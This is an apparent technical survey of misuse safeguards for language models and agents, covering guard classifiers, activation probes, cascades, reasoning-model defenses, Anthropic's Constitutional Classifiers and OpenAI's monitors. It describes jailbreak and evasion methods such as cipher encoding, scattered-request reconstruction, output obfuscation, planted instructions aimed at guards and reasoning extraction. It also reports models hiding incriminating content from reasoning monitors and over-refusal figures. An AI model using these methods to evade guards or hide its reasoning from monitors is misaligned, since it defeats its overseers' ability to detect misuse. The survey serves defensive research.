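The preferred probe missed 26% of conversations that gradually became malicious and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A cascade accepts inputs with a low probe score, flags those with a high score and sends the uncertain cases to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the margins of error are wide. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covered only inputs and did not test whether a probe could flag an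 agent partway through its work.

### Checks that block and checks that run afterwards

An operator can make the agent wait for a check only before actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, and run other checks alongside the main model. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small separate classifier can read the prompt in parallel with the main model without delaying the first word of the answer. In an agent, a guard could read a tool result while the main model writes its next call, and the harness would wait only if the guard finished after the main model.

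Running the guard model only after the session ends adds no delay and processes the 400,000 tokens once, but it cannot block any of the agent's actions. The model makes one decision per session, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time instead of interrupting the user.

Combining the two kinds of check in the example, with 20 blocking checks that each use an 8,000-token window and one full review, would require 560,000 tokens, or 1.4 times the length of the record instead of 100 times. But in the patent application case, the blocking check at step 190 would not cover the earlier requests, and the review would find the deletion only after the last copy was gone.

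## Reasoning models: what extended reasoning did to the defenses

The main model has to read the session anyway, so if it can recognize misuse, its operator can save some of the cost of a separate guard. Reasoning models looked promising for this because they can examine a request before answering it. But their reasoning gave developers a new kind of text to check. Developers then built guard models that reason too.

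### Teaching a model the written policy

Developers had mostly taught chat models to refuse by example. They used a written policy to label answers as good or bad, but trained the model only on the labels, so it had to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy itself, which the company used for o1 and its related reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
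2. It gives this model a set of prompts, each with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A scoring model that also has the policy filters out poor results.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model thus learns to recall the rules without having them in its input.
5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy.

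In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payments in a simple cipher. The model decodes it while reasoning, recognizes an attempt to evade the police and refuses. A filter that cannot decode the text has little information to judge it by, and LLM Guard detected none of the base64 prompts in the BELLS tests.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks without often refusing harmless requests. This comparison doesn't show how much reasoning at answer time contributed, because the models also differed in training.

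The method works less reliably when a small model learns from a larger one's reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters this way and sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight samples were safe. An attacker can exploit this by asking again. If a model answers unsafely 30% of the time, five independent tries have an 83% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer.

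The unsafe answers' internal activations were also closer to those of the original model. Choosing the least similar of eight answers cut attack success by 28–35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores substantially, by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a knowledge test. In an agent, generating eight candidates raises the same problem as SmoothLLM, because the harness must not execute all of them.

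### More reasoning at answer time

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason longer. The OpenAI researchers changed only the amount of reasoning, without training the models against the attacks or telling them what to expect.

Many of the tasks had an unambiguous correct answer. In one set, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. More reasoning usually brought the attack success rate close to zero. In some arithmetic tests, the rate first rose as reasoning increased, apparently because a model that reasoned very little could not follow the attacker's pattern either.

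Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
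| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the work for a human attacker, but about one attempt in 23 still succeeded, which would hardly slow an automated attack. Each level was tested with 80 transferred prompts, so the differences in their success rate among the top three levels could easily be due to chance.

More reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests, even when Zaremba and colleagues scored only the worst tenth of the answers. It helped little against an attacking model that could reword a request up to 25 times. That model usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful purpose from the wording. In one example, it turned an openly dangerous request into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools.

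Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the policy. The model may have followed its policy by answering the reworded question, while the grader counted the answer as help with the original one. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more accurately with more time but cannot fix an ambiguous one. From the operator's point of view, though, the attacker has still obtained useful information.

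### Replications on open models

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, but Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of the limit. In the injection tests, the prompt explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, so they had a clear rule to apply when they reasoned for longer.

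*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested several models and types of attack and found that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. An operator therefore can't expect to fix a poorly trained model by raising its reasoning setting.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined how much reasoning affects the decision to refuse. They trained a linear probe to predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, and it achieved an AUC of 0.84–0.95 across four open models. When they kept the first fifth of the reasoning and had the model finish from there several times, the decision rarely changed.

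An early decision can still be a good one, since the model has already processed the whole prompt by then. Stronger evidence comes from turning the reasoning off, which left the majority decision unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. No model handled both harmful and harmless prompts better with reasoning. With it, three models tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

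Ri and colleagues also tested nine defenses designed for reasoning models. Most made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, and some made it less safe. Inserting a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's attack success rate from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised its over-refusal rate from 21.2% to 49.1%. ThinkSafe, a training method, lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these rates are higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic.

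OpenAI's recent models show that better training can still improve refusal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new robustness training, not longer reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model also refuses fewer harmless requests.

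In the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The card also reports tests in which attackers adapt over several turns and Astra passes only if it withstands all n attempts. This measure is much stricter, since a model that had an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt would withstand ten attempts only 41% of the time.

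### Harmful detail in the reasoning

Filters on the prompt and final answer do not cover the reasoning in between. In one example from *TRACE: An Evidence-Grounded Benchmark for Safety Evaluation of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhenyu Wu, Siyuan Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to get mace past airport security. The model refuses in its final answer, but its reasoning describes ways to hide the mace.

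The TRACE benchmark, unrelated to the attack and the guard of the same name, has 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, reasoning and an answer. Three other models labeled each part by majority vote, rating 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the answers unsafe. These similar totals do not show how often the reasoning is unsafe when the model refuses, especially as two of the four models that produced the responses had had their refusal behavior removed.

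The evidence about guards is clearer in the benchmark, where 14 of 18 did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on reasoning. The table shows F1 scores for some of the guards.

| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
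| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

WildGuard scored 27 points lower on reasoning than on prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard scored only four points lower, so a guard's score on prompts is a poor guide to how well it will check reasoning. The guards were also bad at identifying the passage that justified their verdict, so a provider could not rely on them to cut out a harmful passage and show the user the rest.

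*HarmThoughts* (2026) provides more detailed data for this task. It labels 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning texts as harmful, safety-preserving or neutral, using 16 subcategories. The texts average about 56 sentences each, and any of those sentences might contain the harmful detail.

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to write something harmful. If each token has at least a probability p of being the first harmful one, Wu and colleagues' argument gives

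P(harmful detail within L tokens) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of introducing dangerous content, the chance that the reasoning contains some is 0.5% after 100 tokens and 55% after 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, and a model that decides early to refuse may add nothing dangerous afterwards. In experiments, the safety of the reasoning on harmful requests fell by 20–40% as the reasoning limit rose to 16,000 tokens, while the safety of the answers stayed about the same. Long reasoning can also weaken refusal. *ReasoningShield* (2025) cites an attack that reduced the refusal rate of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from 98% to 2%.

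### Hiding, summarizing and checking the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold or summarize the raw reasoning, which keeps most harmful detail from the user, but hidden reasoning can sometimes be extracted. Wu and colleagues describe a competition in which participants extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A summary could also repeat a harmful detail, so it needs checking like any other output. With an open model, the user can read the raw reasoning directly.

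Hiding a model's reasoning text does not stop tool calls the model makes while reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated such calls with planted instructions. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a working agent. An operator still has to check these calls before they run, wherever they occur in the model's output.

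Developers could train models to keep their reasoning free of harmful text, but a model might then learn to omit the evidence a monitor needs rather than abandon a harmful plan. OpenAI left the reasoning of its open guard models largely unrestricted for a similar reason, and its model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* advises developers not to show the raw text to general users.

Checking the reasoning may become less useful anyway. OpenAI, which monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor did and includes less incriminating information in it. The AI newsletter Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve math problems without writing any reasoning, including ones that take a human expert about half an hour. These findings mainly concern models that might misbehave on their own, but a misuse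 monitor would also miss harmful planning that a model never writes down.

### Guards that reason about a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. Like Llama Guard, it takes the operator's policy as part of its input, but it reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an operator can change the model's rules by editing the policy text, without the thousands of labeled examples and retraining that a conventional classifier needs whenever its policy changes.

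OpenAI developed the reasoning approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its judgments matched those of human experts. The company then trained its open gpt-oss models to do the same kind of work.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the internal test, each model applied several policies at once and got credit only if every label was correct. The other two tests used F1 scores to measure performance on collections of moderation examples and chatbot queries.

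| Model | All policy labels correct | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because a model has to get every policy right at once. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time. Training for the task mattered more than size in this test, since the smaller guard beat the larger general model by 11 points. On the other two sets, the guards beat the models OpenAI built them from by only 2 to 4 points. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of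 good examples can still be more accurate.

A guard that accepts a policy may not follow it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a piece of content had violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict 64% of the time without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard, did so 36% of the time, which suggests that it relied heavily on what it had learned to consider harmful.

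Long policies are another difficulty. In *SafePyramid* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6% when given a complete policy and 52.4% when given one rule at a time. GPT-5.5 scored 54.2% and 55.5% under the same conditions. An operator can therefore improve a smaller guard by splitting the policy, but a 20-rule policy then takes 20 checks.

An attacker might also put instructions to the guard in the content it reviews, such as a line in a file telling it to label the file safe. OpenAI tested a related problem by having users try to make the models output a phrase that the system instructions prohibited. The smaller safeguard model resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The test covered chat rather than classification, but the result is a reason to test the guard with hostile content before using it on tool results.

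### The time that reasoning takes

*AdaGuard* (2026) is a guard that can either reason about every case or choose when to reason. It produced 1,069 tokens per check when reasoning about every case and 669 in the selective mode. The selective mode took 7.45 seconds per check, or about 25 minutes over 200 agent steps. On the study's combined tests, the specialized guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 90.5%, and Gemma 4, a general model with no guard training, had 90.3%. A business that already runs a capable general model may gain little accuracy from adding a specialized guard.

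*SingGuard* (2026) also limits reasoning to difficult cases. It first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and continues to reason only if its confidence is below a threshold τ. If the first verdict takes 0.2 seconds and 10% of cases need another 7 seconds of reasoning, the average check takes 0.9 seconds. Raising τ catches more mistakes but takes more time, and mistakes made with high confidence still get no further reasoning.

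OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content in areas such as biology, then has Safety Reasoner examine it. OpenAI sometimes runs the second check alongside the product so that users don't have to wait, but safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computation in some launches. The published guards are less demanding to run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, according to its model card. It fits on a single H100 processor.

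### What stronger refusal leaves for input filters

An input filter now adds little to a well-trained model's defenses against plainly worded harmful requests and old gibberish suffixes. Even the small undefended models in Mia and colleagues' test gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of the plain harmful prompts. A perplexity filter that flags 6–9% of ordinary instructions would probably cause more trouble than it prevented in these cases, unless flagged text went to another check instead of being blocked.

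Many of the requests that still succeed, such as politely worded dual-use questions and individual pieces of a task split across several requests, would also pass the old filters. Better refusal has therefore made these filters much less necessary, but it has not solved the problems that the filters also missed.

A separate content guard is still useful if it catches requests that get past the main model. The probability that a harmful request gets past both is

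P(both fail) = P(model complies) × P(guard misses it, given that the model complies)

If the model complies with 8.5% of attacks, as in Astra's cybersecurity tests, and a guard misses 30% of those, about 2.6% of all attacks get through. If the same disguises get past both the model and the guard, and the guard misses 90%, 7.7% still get through. The guard's usual miss rate is not a safe estimate of its miss rate on these attacks, because attacks that get past a strong model may also be unusually difficult for the guard. OpenAI measured Astra's refusals without its production classifiers, but kept those classifiers when it released the model.

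A guard is easier to justify when an operator hosts an open model that refuses poorly, or has rules that the model's developer did not train it to follow. An input filter also helps when a product displays the model's reasoning as it is generated. The model may write harmful details before it refuses, and blocking the prompt prevents the reasoning from starting.

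## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The first version, from January 2025, had the usual design of a chat defense, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's reply. Over the next year, testers found ways past it, and Anthropic rebuilt it to judge the input and reply together using a small fraction of the compute.

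### The 2025 version

The classifiers are named after a constitution, a written list of what they should block and what they should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives one for chemical weapons. It prohibits help with acquiring, producing or spreading the most dangerous chemicals, and permits many other topics, such as school experiments, household products and common medicines. The list of permitted topics keeps the classifiers from flagging all chemistry as harmful.

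The researchers turned the constitution into training data in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote requests on each topic, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. A second model filtered out accidental refusals.
3. The researchers varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks.
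4. They added harmless requests and replies from contractors to limit false alarms.

To cover a new threat, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new examples instead of collecting and labeling conversations by hand.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. The output classifier stopped the reply too late in 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

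A prototype of the classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a bug bounty program. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. One report that seemed to show one had exploited a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was 14% with only Claude's own refusals, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

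Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone, with many more permitted topics. These cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the paper. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. Nearly all of the extra computation went into processing the input, because the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and only 600 of reply.

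Anthropic also opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions, four got past all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Successful participants often encoded the reply or replaced dangerous words with harmless ones.

### Deployment with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, with the classifiers as the central protection against misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model needed ASL-3. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

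Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out why the company considered this sufficient. It assumes that a would-be attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once is of little use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a simple model. Suppose a project has N steps, and each step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. If the attacker gets detailed answers to 60% of the questions and partial answers to the rest, then

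P(success) = (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)ᴺ = 0.77ᴺ

For ten steps, this is 7%, compared with 60% for an attacker with an unguarded model. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and repeat a failed step, so the classifiers would help less than this calculation suggests.

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get past the classifiers. It planned to find new ones through slower checks of past traffic, a bug bounty, and monitoring of public forums and black markets, and then to retrain the classifiers on variations of them. In a trial, this retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Biologists can therefore face a high refusal rate even when the rate across all traffic is low. Anthropic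 lets some organizations it has vetted use the model without the classifiers.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers protect less well against projects that need only a little guidance. It thinks attackers are unlikely to get enough help by asking questions that look benign, because it designed the classifiers to block such attempts. Brown and colleagues' success in splitting biology questions for GPT-5 is a reason to test that belief, although GPT-5 does not have these classifiers.

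### Two weaknesses

Government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked several versions of the classifiers before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they had unusually good access, including the classifiers' scores and versions of the model without safeguards. They got past an early version with a false note that a person had reviewed the content, a flaw that Anthropic patched. Anthropic restructured the system after they found a universal jailbreak that disguised the whole exchange.

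*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of the older design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the parts of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless input, such as program code, and has the model put them together. No single passage looks harmful to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model answer in substitute words or riddles. The output classifier doesn't receive the input that explains them, so the answer looks to it like a harmless text about, say, food flavorings.

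An attacker can use both methods at once and get past both classifiers. The disguise also makes the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. This gap suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier evaluates a model's reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. As the model generates its reply, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens, using the whole prompt and the earlier part of the reply as context.

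Classifying the full exchange helps against reconstruction because the model often reassembles the scattered request in its reply. It helps against obfuscation because the classifier also has the text that explains the substitute words. The researchers needed no new training method and ran their standard input classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the full exchange.

The disadvantage was a 50% increase in the system's computation, because the new output classifier was the size of Haiku, larger than the model it replaced.

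### A cascade with a linear probe

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and checked all traffic. It passed about 10% of the traffic to the second, which made the final decision, so the researchers could set the first classifier's threshold very low. This system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline would have reduced computation by a factor of three without the cascade, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

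In the final system, a linear probe replaced the small first classifier. It multiplies the main model's activations at token t by a set of learned weights and adds them up:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ contains the activations from all of the model's layers, and the probe learns W and b. A positive score zₜ means the exchange is more likely harmful than not. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

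Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the probe averages them over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores +20 and its 15 neighbors score −4 each, the average is −2.5, which doesn't trigger an alarm. In use, the probe keeps a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2025 that a probe averaging over the entire input did worse than even the smallest separate classifier they tested.

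The probe passes an exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 if the score exceeds a threshold. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.7, so a classifier score that strongly indicates a harmless exchange can outweigh a probe score that mildly indicates a harmful one. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, probably because the probe uses the main model's internal state while the classifier uses only the text. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason not to use it alone.

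A cascade gives attackers a new target, its first stage. As noted in the 2025 work on probes, if an attacker can get that stage to classify an exchange as harmless with high confidence, the exchange never reaches the stronger classifier.

### Why harmless openings stay harmless

The training data label each exchange as a whole, but the probe has to score it while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question about laboratory equipment, but one stays harmless and the other turns into a request for a weapon. A probe trained to predict the final label at every token would get the same opening with both labels and learn to rate it 50% likely to be harmful. It would then flag many ordinary conversations.

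Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that depends on the probe's own averaged score, z̄ₜ:

Loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function σ converts a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalizes probabilities that differ from the label. The sum in the weight runs over all positions s in the exchange. The researchers set τ to 1, where τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores.

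If the probe gives −4 throughout the opening of a harmful exchange and +4 where the harm appears, a position in the harmful part has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of one in the opening. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating the opening harmless, even though the whole exchange is labeled "harmful".

The same weights penalize false alarms in harmless exchanges. If 999 positions score −4 and one scores +4, the +4 position carries about 75% of the total weight. This suits a system that checks a reply as the model writes it, because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

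### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack all four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
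|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large saving in computation, with the final system using roughly 1% as much as the main model. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would mean 500 refusals per million exchanges.

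The falling rates are weaker evidence of greater robustness than they appear, because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the testing conditions for the two cascades by replacing four of the questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000 and giving testers sample questions with grading criteria. These changes probably all helped the attackers.

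Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, after 27 hours of work on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty program also found none against the first cascade, but experts outside the program later found some with considerable effort and automated tools, so finding none in one program doesn't prove that none exist.

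The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the oldest system, while Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38%, but the two figures come from different systems and measure different things. Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,000 conversations, and 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model. For the comparison in the table, Cunningham and colleagues built a new version of the old design with a CBRN constitution. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured refusals in its first week on real traffic. The 2025 classifiers had much looser limits on false alarms.

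How much credit the rebuild deserves for reducing refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%, and the final system refuses slightly more than either of the two systems before it.

### From answers to agent sessions

All of these results concern CBRN weapons, so they do not show how well the method would work for cyberattacks, where the same command can be legitimate or criminal, as in the espionage campaign. Anthropic has other safeguards for other kinds of misuse, including a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*) and Claude's own safety ratings of its conversations (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

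The testers' goal was also to get written answers to questions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that testing a chatbot with preset questions did not show how the classifiers would perform in other settings, and the later tests kept the same format. An exchange classifier could in principle read a tool call as part of the reply, but none of these tests judged an attack by what a tool did.

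The researchers also didn't test the probe on very long inputs. In their probe analysis, they truncated the recorded exchanges at 20,000 tokens, barely more than the average input in Anthropic's 2025 traffic sample and a twentieth of the 400,000-token agent session used earlier to estimate costs. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, says Google's probes failed catastrophically on long inputs when trained on short ones. Anthropic's probe may do better, because it raises an alarm when its average score over a short stretch of text is high, much as the Google design that coped well with long inputs does. But false alarms can still add up over a long session, even if the rate per exchange is low.

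Since the rebuild, AISI has developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it calls "the best defended systems".

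## Chat-era components in the production safeguards of 2026

AI companies combine classifiers with other safeguards because testers keep finding ways past even the strongest ones. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organization GovAI, divides current practice into five kinds: filtering the data a model learns from, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Nearly all the chat-era defenses used further training or monitoring. They dealt with how a system should respond to a given text and rarely with who had sent the text or what the model had learned.

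### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's system cards from 2025 describe a two-tier monitor in which a fast classifier picks out exchanges on sensitive topics, such as biology, and a reasoning guard decides whether to block them. The classifier descends from guard models such as Llama Guard, but its task is easier, because recognizing biology is simpler than recognizing help with a weapon. Jain and colleagues suggested a similar combination in 2023, in which a perplexity filter would pass suspicious prompts to another defense instead of discarding them.

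A harmful exchange has to trigger both tiers before the system blocks it:

P(blocked) = P(topic recognized) × P(harm recognized, given the topic)

If the first tier recognizes 95% of harmful exchanges and the second recognizes 85% of those, the system blocks 81%. In return, the expensive model reads very little. If 2% of ordinary traffic concerns biology and the reasoning model wrongly blocks 1% of that, only 0.02% of ordinary traffic is affected. (All these rates are illustrative.)

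Selecting conversations by topic probably works better for biology than for cybersecurity. Most conversations have nothing to do with viruses or toxins, but nearly everything a coding agent handles, including scripts, network addresses and login errors, could also be part of an intrusion. A first tier for cyberattacks therefore has to either send much of the traffic to the next tier or assess the user's purpose.

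### OpenAI's account of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for unusual behavior so staff can intervene. The blocking classifiers cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI uses the same configuration for its employees as for the public.

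Safeguards now block actions as well as requests, which is a change from the chat era. In Codex, the Auto-Review feature evaluates operations that look dangerous and refers them back to the user. OpenAI requires its employees to use it by default. Auto-Review protects honest users from an agent's mistakes or from planted instructions, but it does little against misuse, because a malicious user would approve the operation.

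After a model's release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). They can combine evidence from several accounts, unlike a classifier that reads one exchange. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as post-launch tools.

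OpenAI has published more about the similar system that monitors its own models for unauthorized behavior. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes, a model that reviews what they find, an investigative agent, a further stage of automated investigation and then a human response. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that the investigators analyze tool use, reasoning and actions, and that the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

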